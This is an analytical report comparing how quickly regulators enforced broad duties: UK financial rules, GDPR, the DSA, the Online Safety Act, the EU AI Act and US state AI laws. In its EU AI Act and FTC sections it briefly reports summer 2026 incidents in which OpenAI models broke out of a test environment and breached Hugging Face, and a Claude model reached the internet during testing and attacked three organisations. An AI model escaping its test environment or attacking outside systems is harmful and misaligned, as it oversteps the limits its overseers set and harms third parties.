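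The first fines issued by Ofcom and the Commission are hardly comparable, although Ofcom's looks far quicker. Ofcom's was £20,000 for unanswered letters, while the Commission's was €120 million against one of the world's best-known platforms. The fines under the broad duties are slightly more comparable. Ofcom was again faster, by about a year and nine months, but against a much weaker opponent.

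The Commission has fined two large platforms, AliExpress and Temu, under the DSA's risk duties, while Ofcom has not fined any large platform. The UK's duties are newer, so this does not show that Ofcom is slower. Its illegal content duties were less than 21 months old in early December 2026, and the Commission had issued no DSA fines when the DSA's duties were that age, in spring 2025. Ofcom would need to fine a large platform by about February 2028 to match the Commission's time to the AliExpress decision.

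The order changes when time is counted from each law's adoption. The suicide forum's fine came just over two and a half years after the British Act passed, and the AliExpress fine came three years and nine months after the DSA's adoption. Ofcom's codes took up more than half of the British period. They may still save time later, if platforms that follow them never have to be investigated, or if platforms that depart from them struggle to defend their own measures against a published benchmark. The Meta and Telegram cases will be the first chance to see whether the codes save time.

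## The UK Consumer Duty, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, began Britain's second attempt at a broad duty of fairness. British regulators had by then worked with such principles for about thirty years, and the FCA wanted a higher standard than Treating Customers Fairly. It published its first proposals for a Consumer Duty on 14 May. The law firm BCLP, in *FCA proposes new Consumer Duty* (2021), asked whether this was Treating Customers Fairly "with bigger teeth". This time the FCA explained the duty before anyone could breach it.

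### From consultation to application

The FCA had first discussed a duty of care publicly in July 2018. The Financial Services Act 2021 required it to consult on such a duty and to make any final rules by 31 July 2022. The FCA held a second consultation in December 2021, this time with draft rules and guidance. It published the final versions on 27 July 2022, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2022).

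The FCA proposed giving firms nine months to prepare. Almost all objected, and most asked for much longer, typically two years. The FCA's *A new Consumer Duty* (2022), the policy statement containing the rules, gave them twelve months. The Duty applied from 31 July 2023 to products on sale or open for renewal. It applied from 31 July 2024 to closed products, such as old pension plans that customers still hold but firms no longer sell, because checking those meant going through outdated computer systems and forgotten terms. The Duty does not cover anything a firm did before these dates.

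### What the Duty requires

The core of the Duty is Principle 12: "a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Where it applies, it replaces Principle 6, on fairness, and Principle 7, on clear communication. Some consumer groups wanted firms to act in customers' "best interests", and some firms preferred "fair" outcomes. The FCA chose "good" partly to make clear that the standard had risen.

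Under the principle, three cross-cutting rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. The December 2021 draft omitted "causing" from the rule on harm. Firms worried that they would be liable for harm outside their control, and the FCA put the word back. A court might have taken years to settle whether firms were liable for such harm.

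More detailed rules cover four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. For a travel policy, the insurer should design the cover for an identifiable group of travellers and charge a price that is reasonable for the benefits. Buyers should be able to understand the exclusions before they pay, and a customer with a cancelled flight should be able to claim without difficulty. The insurer must also monitor whether customers get these results.

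The FCA published 121 pages of guidance on the same day as the rules, a year before the Duty applied. Firms had waited years for comparable guidance on Principle 6. The new guidance carries over the Principle 6 material. Conduct that would have breached Principle 6 is likely to breach Principle 12 too, but following the old guidance may not be enough to comply.

Even so, the Duty leaves a lot to judgement. The FCA asks what a prudent firm would do with the same product, and does not expect firms to protect customers from risks those customers understood and accepted. Fair value has been the hardest part. *FCA enforcement of the Consumer Duty*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, calls value assessments "inherently contestable".

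### Investigations, reviews and interventions

The FCA warned from the start that it did not expect to use its enforcement powers immediately. It opened its first investigation under the Duty in August 2024. The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 1* (2026), a newsletter of 28 January, reported six investigations, mainly about fair value. By 7 July there were 11, according to *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026). Six of the 11 concern insurance, including one into whether a travel insurer "hollowed out" a policy by stripping features from it.

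The FCA had also commissioned about 30 skilled-person reviews that refer to the Duty, in which an outside expert examines a firm and reports on what is wrong. Linklaters notes that the FCA increasingly builds its investigations on the experts' findings, so a review can be an early stage of enforcement as well as an alternative to it.

*Enforcement Watch 2* also reports that the FCA intervened 382 times in the last financial year. That figure covers all the FCA's work, including money laundering controls, and the FCA has not published how many interventions relied on the Duty. The FCA's *Enforcement data* lists 369 measures that firms agreed to and 13 that the FCA imposed, which add up to 382. Most of the agreed measures were "voluntary requirements", under which a firm accepts a restriction on its business.

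No fine for breaching the Duty had appeared in public reports by early December 2026. The FCA's *2026 fines* (2026) lists 19 fines from January to the end of September, 17 of them on individuals. Neither of the two fines on firms involved Principle 12.

| Measure | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First consultation to final rules | 14 May 2021 | 27 July 2022 | About 1 year 2½ months |
| Final rules to application | 27 July 2022 | 31 July 2023 | About 1 year |
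| First investigation | 31 July 2023 | August 2024 | About 1 year |
| First fine, contested case and final ruling | 31 July 2023 | None by early December 2026 | At least 3 years 4 months |

### What changed without a fine

The largest sum in the FCA's July newsletter comes from a review of how insurers valued vehicles. The FCA expects about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million in redress, roughly £740 each. It lists the case among interventions that used the Duty "or rules that work alongside it", so the redress cannot be attributed to the Duty alone.

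One fund manager could not show that it gave investors fair value or that it monitored how they fared. The FCA invited it to sign a voluntary requirement that stopped it from accepting new investors or money, launching funds, or taking fees from its existing funds. The firm is now in liquidation. Such requirements are only partly voluntary, because the FCA can impose them on a firm that refuses. Losing all fee income can also hurt a small firm more than a fine would.

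Other changes were minor. A financial adviser tried to charge a customer £800 for the time it spent handling their complaint. In an FCA blog post, *The not-so-fine print*, Montgomery (2026) explains that the regulator thought the charge could deter legitimate complaints and was inconsistent with the Duty. The adviser changed its contracts. The Duty only supplemented the legal argument, because the FCA's contracts team works mainly under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which lets it ask a court to ban an unfair term.

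The FCA also estimates that its use of the fair value rules saves people who pay for insurance monthly about £157 million a year. Together with the vehicle redress, this far exceeds the FSA's fines over PPI sales up to 2010. But other firms learn less from an intervention than from a contested decision. They can read in a newsletter that a fund manager failed to show fair value, but not how high its fees were or how it had defended them.

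### Why courts are unlikely to rule soon

Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty. The FCA consulted on giving them that right and decided against it "at this time", so that firms could adapt without the threat of lawsuits. Consumer groups replied that the threat would make firms comply. They also pointed out that without a right to sue, the FCA could not use its main statutory power to set up an industry-wide redress scheme for breaches of the Duty. The FCA has left open whether to add the right later, perhaps only for the four outcomes. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but its decisions do not set legal precedent.

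That leaves disputes between firms and the FCA, which firms usually settle. As in the Citigroup case, no tribunal then reviews the regulator's reading of the rule. A firm that settles early gets a 30% discount on its fine. In March 2025, the FCA fined the London Metal Exchange £9.2 million for unrelated failings, according to the FCA's *2025 fines* (2025). Without the discount, the fine would have been about £13.2 million.

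Interventions have not produced rulings either. A firm can challenge an imposed requirement in the Upper Tribunal, but none did so in 2025/26. In the only court case that the FCA has described from its Duty investigations, the Claims Protection Agency, which found customers for law firms pursuing motor finance claims, tried to stop the FCA from naming it as a firm under investigation. The High Court dismissed the claim in a two-part judgment completed on 2 January 2026. The judges decided the case on the FCA's publicity policy and did not have to decide what a good outcome is.

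The next clarification of the Duty will probably come from the FCA. Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View+* (2026) reports that a consultation on changes would close on 18 September, with final rules expected in early 2027, about three and a half years after the Duty began to apply. Under the proposed changes, investment firms that follow separate disclosure rules would generally satisfy the consumer understanding outcome, although they might still have to test whether customers understand the documents. That would give them some of the protection that the banks failed to win in the 2011 PPI case.

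### Slow enforcement or effective supervision

The lack of fines could mean that the FCA is slow to punish, or that supervisors now correct problems early enough that fewer need punishment.

According to its own data, the FCA closed 26 regulatory operations, meaning investigations with no criminal side, in 2025/26, and the median one had been open for between four and five years. At that pace, an investigation that began in August 2024 would end between August 2028 and August 2029. The median probably overstates how long new cases will take, because the FCA has been clearing out old ones. The FCA also reports that ten operations reached a public outcome in 16 months or less between July 2024 and March 2026. A case against Sapia Partners, over its failure to protect client money, took only 12 months, but Sapia cooperated and agreed to pay more than £19 million to clients of another firm, WealthTek.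 The FCA did not fine it (*Sapia agrees to pay more than £19m to WealthTek clients after failing* (2026)). A firm that disputes whether its prices are fair is unlikely to cooperate as readily.

Some investigations may never lead to a penalty. The FCA closed 44% of all its operations in 2025/26 without further action, and at that rate about five of the 11 would end the same way.

The evidence for supervision is the money firms have returned and the changes they have made to their conduct. Linklaters argues that the FCA has used the Duty to get firms to make changes without the time and expense of an investigation. In September 2025 the consumer group Which? formally complained that the FCA had used its enforcement powers too little against home and travel insurers. The FCA stressed in its response how much it had achieved without them. By July 2026, however, four of the FCA's 11 investigations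 were into firms in that market, which gives the complaint some support.

If interventions were replacing fines, they should have risen as fines fell. Fines on firms dropped from 16 in 2024/25 to seven in 2025/26. The FCA also closed fewer operations, down from 81 to 36, which Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* describes as consistent with a policy of keeping full investigations for the most serious cases. Interventions supported by the FCA's specialist team fell from 140 to 137, and these are the only intervention figures it has published on the same basis for both years. Simpler interventions may have increased, but the FCA has published no full count for years before 2025/26.

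Firms' conduct has not improved everywhere, either. *What does 'fair value' look like in practice?* (Walters, 2026), an FCA blog post on consumer finance, describes a credit card provider that compared the cashback and other benefits customers received with the fees and interest they paid. Weaker firms instead relied on assumptions, or treated all their customers as one group, so they could not tell whether some were paying more for less. In July 2026 the FCA also found that some firms' monitoring was not clearly focused on customer outcomes (Investment Week, *FCA flags weak customer outcome focus in firms' monitoring frameworks*, 2026). The FSA had found much the same weakness in 2008, at the second deadline of Treating Customers Fairly.

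Slow enforcement explains the lack of fines better than successful supervision does. The FCA considers 11 cases serious enough to investigate, and none has yet led to a public penalty. Supervision could not have made all of these investigations unnecessary, because restrictions on firms mostly protect future customers. The Claims Protection Agency, for example, had already agreed to stop taking on new customers, but the FCA still thought it had to investigate how the firm had treated existing ones. Supervision may still prevent many breaches that would otherwise have become cases.

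Complaints data could test whether supervision works. In 2022 the FCA said it would judge the Duty partly by whether the Ombudsman upheld fewer complaints about poor value and unexpected fees. Those complaints should fall faster in markets where the FCA has intervened than in similar markets where it has not. Another test is how often a firm needs a second intervention for the same failing, but outsiders cannot easily count these cases. The FCA usually publishes voluntary requirements on its register of firms. However, the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that nobody can search the register for firms under such requirements, and the FCA may remove an entry once the firm has fixed the problem.

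The most useful evidence would come from large firms that think the FCA has misread the Duty. If they change their prices anyway, supervision is achieving what fines and judgments achieved under earlier regimes. Most of the interventions the FCA has described involve small firms or clear failings, and a small firm whose business the FCA has frozen may give in because it cannot afford to wait for a tribunal.

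## Principles applied to AI, 2021 to 2026

Governments have tried to bring AI under broad duties in three ways. The UK wrote new principles without legal force. The EU and several American states passed new statutes. Other regulators applied older laws, written for other products, to AI systems as they appeared.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a convenient common starting date. The British government published its AI principles on 29 March 2023, and Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT under the GDPR the next day. The first EU duties written for models like the one behind ChatGPT took effect on 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after the launch. The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later.

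### Britain's five principles

The government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Current regulators, such as the FCA and Ofcom, were to apply the principles under their existing powers. The paper did not propose an AI regulator.

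Ministers also planned a statutory duty requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. They postponed it to let regulators try the principles first, and because they feared that new legal requirements would hold back innovation. The duty would have been weak even if Parliament had passed it, because it would have bound regulators but not firms, and a regulator that considered a principle but decided not to act on it would probably have complied.

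In February 2024, the government responded to its consultation by keeping the duty under review and asking regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The Labour government that took office that July promised to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but had passed no such law by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

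No firm can breach the five principles, so more than three years and eight months after publication they still have no application date from which to measure a delay. British regulators have acted on AI, and a defender could say the white paper always meant them to do so under existing law. But it is hard to see what the principles added. When Ofcom opened its case over the Grok chatbot in January 2026, every legal provision it cited came from the Online Safety Act.

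### How general-purpose models got into the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. It banned a few practices, placed detailed duties on "high-risk" uses such as choosing between job applicants, and placed few or no duties on most other uses.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers had to add a clause for such models midway through the negotiations, according to *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024). The paper argues that the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had taken off after it passed.

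Slow lawmaking helped the EU's AI Act, because the bill could still be changed when ChatGPT arrived. The GDPR covered ChatGPT from the first day without a new clause, because its duty to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently had already applied for four and a half years.

Some of the added duties are specific and others are broad. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the data used to train it. Developers must also keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models that are not among the most powerful. Developers of the most powerful models must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is roughly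 the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

Reuel and Undheim object that better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computation, and that developers might train models to just under the threshold. They also write that the Act has no provision for updating the threshold, but the final text lets the Commission change it and add individual models that fall below it. Their other objections still hold unless the Commission uses those powers quickly.

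### The AI Act's timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with much of its detail still to be written. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, the Commission's AI Office might have to produce up to 60 documents, including guidelines, templates and methodologies. One was the code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show that they comply. It was due on 2 May 2025, three months before the duties applied, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before they applied.

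The technical standards for high-risk systems were even later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties that depended on them, and Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new dates.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | About 3 years 3 months |
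| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | About 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | About 5 years 3 months |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | About 6 years 7 months |
| Duties on high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | About 7 years 3 months |

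The delay of a year or more shows a drawback of putting fixed dates in a statute. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the main duties take effect only once the first codes are in place. The AI Act's high-risk duties would have applied on schedule whether or not firms had standards to follow, so the EU had to pass another law to postpone them.

### Whether the EU has opened its first cases

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either OpenAI or Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. But in December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies,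 as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

The requests concern incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission wanted more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

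Its legal position is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers questioned that reading in October. The dispute resembles Google's argument over which authority could fine it under the GDPR, because a court could decide the case without ruling on what adequate risk assessment means.

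The Commission sent the requests about two months after it gained its powers, so it could hardly have acted much sooner. A penalty would take far longer. The Commission's first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, took nearly two years from opening to fine. An AI Act case that opened in December 2026 and took as long would end in late 2028. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

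### American state laws

Three American states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models, with much less time between signing and taking effect than the EU allowed.

| Law | Signed | In effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | About 3 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Just over 1 year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | 5 to 6 months; about 1½ years for audits |

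The laws can start quickly because they let developers write most of the detail. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state does not have to define "safe" before these duties begin, and if it brings a case, it can compare the developer's conduct with its published framework.

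A developer can write a weak framework and comply with it fully. Illinois's law partly addresses this problem. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but whether an auditor can do much about a weak framework depends on the audit standard.

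The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's act will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that the state has opened registration. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company with billions in revenue, a $1 million fine is closer to the small PPI fines than to the GDPR's maximum of 4% of revenue.

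Counting from signature understates how long California took. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, but the state had already spent most of two years working toward it. He had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, exactly one year before the signing.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted before any of these laws existed. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened its case on its own initiative after reading press reports about the bug. On 30 March, according to Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023), it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The order came ten days after the bug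 and four months after ChatGPT's launch.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a list of changes, most of them by 30 April. The changes listed in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) include a plan to keep out children under 13, and older minors without their parents' consent, and a publicity campaign by 15 May to tell Italians how OpenAI trained its algorithms on their data. The service returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. DW reported that by then OpenAI had published more about how it used data and let users object to some uses. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is otherwise critical of the authorities, credits the ban with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. Some of these changes reached users across Europe.

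Punishment was much slower. The Rome court's judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), sets out the steps. The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches on 26 January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal ground for using personal data, had told people too little, and had failed to check users' ages, report the data breach to the Garante or run the earlier campaign. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's decision.

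The court ruled on only one of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer the right authority. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante's formal notice, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that the pending case should then have gone to the Irish authority.

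The Garante had foreseen the objection, so it had sent Ireland the breaches it thought were continuing and kept those that had ended before February 2024. The judge rejected the distinction, relying largely on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which the judge acknowledged was not binding law. In discussing the transfer of cases, the opinion states that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". The judge also objected that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the merits of a case to find out who could bring it.

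The Garante was eight and a half months too late, whereas France's CNIL had fined Google one day before Google's Irish company took on responsibility for European data.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that the ruling may leave no authority able to act on launch-period conduct. Ireland can lead a case because the company has an establishment there, and the scholars doubt that this power covers breaches that ended before the establishment existed. A company could then launch first, open an Irish office once a fine looked likely and avoid the fine. They think the EU Court of Justice may have to settle the point. Other national authorities apparently took a different view of Ireland's powers, since the judgment records that several had already sent it their files on OpenAI. But the Cross-Border Data Forum found in March 2026 that no other authority in Europe had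 published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, although Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations in 2023.

Because of the annulment, the courts have not decided in this case whether OpenAI had a lawful ground for training on personal data. That question matters far more to other developers than which authority was in charge. In March 2026 the Garante was still waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal.

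### Later data protection cases

The Garante moved faster with the next chatbot, DeepSeek. The Chinese company of that name released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within days millions of people had downloaded its app. On 30 January the Garante restricted how the two companies behind the app could process Italian users' data, a decision that Garante Privacy (2026) lists as its first of the year. The restriction was still in place in March 2026. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so about a dozen authorities were investigating it separately.

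Authorities have also acted before a system reached people. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later, in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and in September X agreed to stop permanently. Neither case produced a fine or a ruling on the law, but both companies changed their plans while it was still easy to do so.

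Fines on AI companies remain small and late. On 9 July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The regulator found gaps in the privacy information, weak age checks, and delays in assessing risks and naming an EU representative. Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, so this fine is less vulnerable to the argument that defeated the fine on OpenAI.

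### Grok and the Online Safety Act

At the end of 2025, people on X were asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, Computer Weekly reported. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women.

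Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January, and X replied by Ofcom's deadline of 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, 18 days after the first posts in the study. Three days later, X told Ofcom that it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

The Online Safety Act places duties on services where users share content with one another, and Ofcom's case is against X as the place where the images appeared. Ofcom did not need a law about image generators, because sharing intimate images without consent was already illegal and X already had a duty to use proportionate measures against it. Those duties would be harder to apply to the same image generator in an app that nobody uses for sharing.

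Nearly eleven months later, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. Its investigators had found that accounts with no age check could sometimes still access pornography on X, and X fixed the fault when they raised it. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the part about children without making a finding, to "progress our case in a timely and efficient way". It must still give X a provisional finding of breach and consider X's reply before it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Once again the conduct changed within days or weeks while the legal question stayed open.

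### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has had power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. Both terms are broad, but decades of cases and a statutory test have narrowed them. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

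In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

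The FTC's statute has no research exemption like the one that troubles the European Commission. If a company told customers that it tested its models safely and did not, the FTC could call that deceptive wherever the failure happened. The FTC would find it harder to treat a breach of another company's servers as an injury to the AI company's own customers. A first violation of the general ban also usually leads only to an order to change conduct, with fines only if the company breaks the order. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

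### Which route acted soonest

The table counts from the event that prompted each step. For the new principles and statutes, that is the launch of ChatGPT.

| Action | Starting event | First step | Delay | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older laws** | | | | |
| Italy, ChatGPT | Bug, 20 March 2023 | Order, 30 March 2023 | 10 days | Service changed; court annulled the fine |
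| Italy, DeepSeek | R1 release, 20 January 2025 | Order, 30 January 2025 | 10 days | Order still in place in March 2026 |
| Ofcom, Grok | Posts from 25 December 2025 | Letter, 5 January 2026 | 11 days | Service changed; investigation open |
| FTC, Anthropic and OpenAI | Incidents, summer 2026 | Inquiry, summer 2026 | At most a few months | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |
| **New statutes** | | | | |
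| EU AI Act, Anthropic and OpenAI | Incidents, summer 2026 | Requests for information, October 2026 | About 3 months | No formal investigation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | About 2 years 8 months | Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Law in effect, 1 January 2026 | About 3 years 1 month | In force |
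| **Principles without legal force** | | | | |
| UK principles | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | White paper, 29 March 2023 | Just under 4 months | No legal force |

Regulators acted on AI much sooner under older laws than under new ones, because the older laws were already enforceable. The GDPR had taken more than six years to go from proposal to application, all before ChatGPT was released. The UK published its AI principles a day before Italy's GDPR order against ChatGPT, but the principles gave officials no power to stop anything.

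These cases make older law look slightly better than it is, partly because they are all ones in which a regulator chose to act. The table omits the authorities that investigated ChatGPT in 2023 without reaching a decision. Laws on intimate images and personal data also clearly cover a photograph of a real person or a leaked conversation. They fit an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers during a test much less well, and for that kind of harm regulators have to rely on the AI Act, the state laws or a stretched reading of "unfair or deceptive".

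## The delays side by side, and what explains them

The older laws that regulators have applied to AI were ready to use because earlier disputes had already tested them. How long that testing took varies widely between regimes. The table below collects the earlier figures, with the end date of each delay in brackets. Where a regime had not reached a step by early December 2026, the entry is "more than" the time that had passed by then.

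| Regime and application date | Announcement to application | First-fine delay | Contested-case delay | Final-ruling delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial principles, 1 December 2001 | Not comparable: earlier principles date from 1990 | At most 3 years 7 months (28 June 2005) | No contested fine; banks sued after about 8 years 10 months (October 2010) | 9 years 4½ months (20 April 2011) |
| GDPR, 25 May 2018: Google in France | 6 years 4 months (from 25 January 2012) | 53 days or about 3½ months (17 July or 12 September 2018) | Just under 8 months (21 January 2019) | About 2 years 1 month (19 June 2020) |
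| GDPR: Amazon in Luxembourg | Same | Same | Just under 3 years 2 months (15 July 2021) | About 7 years 9½ months (12 March 2026), penalty still undecided |
| GDPR: WhatsApp in Ireland | Same | Same | About 3 years 3 months (2 September 2021) | More than 8 years 6 months |
| UK Consumer Duty, 31 July 2023 | About 2 years 2½ months (from 14 May 2021) | More than 3 years 4 months | More than 3 years 4 months | More than 3 years 4 months |
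| EU Digital Services Act, end of August 2023 | About 2 years 8½ months (from 15 December 2020) | About 2 years 3 months (5 December 2025) | At most 2 years 11 months (20 July 2026) | More than 3 years 3 months |
| UK Online Safety Act, 17 March 2025 | About 5 years 11 months (from 8 April 2019) | Just under 7 months (13 October 2025) | More than 1 year 8½ months | More than 1 year 8½ months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | About 4 years 3 months (from 21 April 2021) | More than 1 year 4 months | More than 1 year 4 months | More than 1 year 4 months |

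The contested-case figure for the Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the latest possible date of the first fine under its risk duties, and it counts as a contested case only if the platform disputes the Commission's reading. The AI Act's figures include a year in which the Commission could not fine anyone.

The delays necessarily grow from left to right, because each step follows the one before. More surprisingly, a quick first fine does not predict a quick settlement. GDPR authorities issued their first fine within four months, but the WhatsApp case is still open after eight and a half years. Ofcom issued its first fine within seven months but has yet to fine a large platform.

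Only three cases, from two regimes, have reached a final ruling. They took about six years and five months on average, but that figure is biased low because it leaves out unfinished cases such as WhatsApp's, which has already lasted two years longer. The three rulings also settled different things, and only the French one upheld a fine. All the regimes are British or European, and the disputes are prominent ones, which are probably slower than most. The table is good evidence that a dispute over a broad duty can take eight years or more, but it doesn't reliably show how long a typical one takes.

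### What larger samples add

Studies of legislation cover many more laws, but they stop before enforcement begins. The law firm Clifford Chance's *How Long Is the EU Legislative Process?* (2025) covers the 46 financial services laws that the EU adopted during the 2019–24 Commission's term. They took between 2 and 51 months from proposal to publication, and 25 on average. The GDPR took 51 months, as long as the slowest of them.

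The average leaves out 22 unfinished proposals that lawmakers passed on to the next Commission. One of them, for a European deposit insurance scheme, dates from 2015. Five emergency laws from the Covid pandemic also lower the average, which would be about 27 months without them.

Publication also comes only partway through the process. Clifford Chance estimates that the EU's regulation on crypto-assets takes more than seven years from start to finish: at least 30 months of preparation, 33 of legislation, 18 of implementation and up to 18 more of transition. Financial supervisors sometimes finished the technical standards for a new law only after it had begun to apply. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to avoid the same problem.

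There is much less data on delays in American AI law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied 684 federal documents to see which risks and sectors they cover. It reports that several provisions took more than a year from proposal to enactment and gives three examples, of 435, 445 and 664 days, but does not calculate an average. The examples concern work against human trafficking, AI training for procurement staff and flood research, so none regulates AI developers.

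The delay between proposal and enactment can be measured only for bills that pass, and few do. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that, of 82,967 bills from the last six Congresses, 558 had AI in their titles, and 14 of those (2.5%) had become law. A few more may still pass because the latest of those Congresses is still sitting. A title search also misses AI provisions inside other bills, such as the flood and trafficking provisions that Hung and colleagues cite.

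*Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* measures the lag from when the technology appeared instead. It estimates more than five years for high-frequency trading (computers buying and selling shares within fractions of a second), more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking. The estimate for cars runs from 2005, when several vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US Defense Department's research agency, to 2011, when Nevada passed a law that left open who would be liable for a crash.

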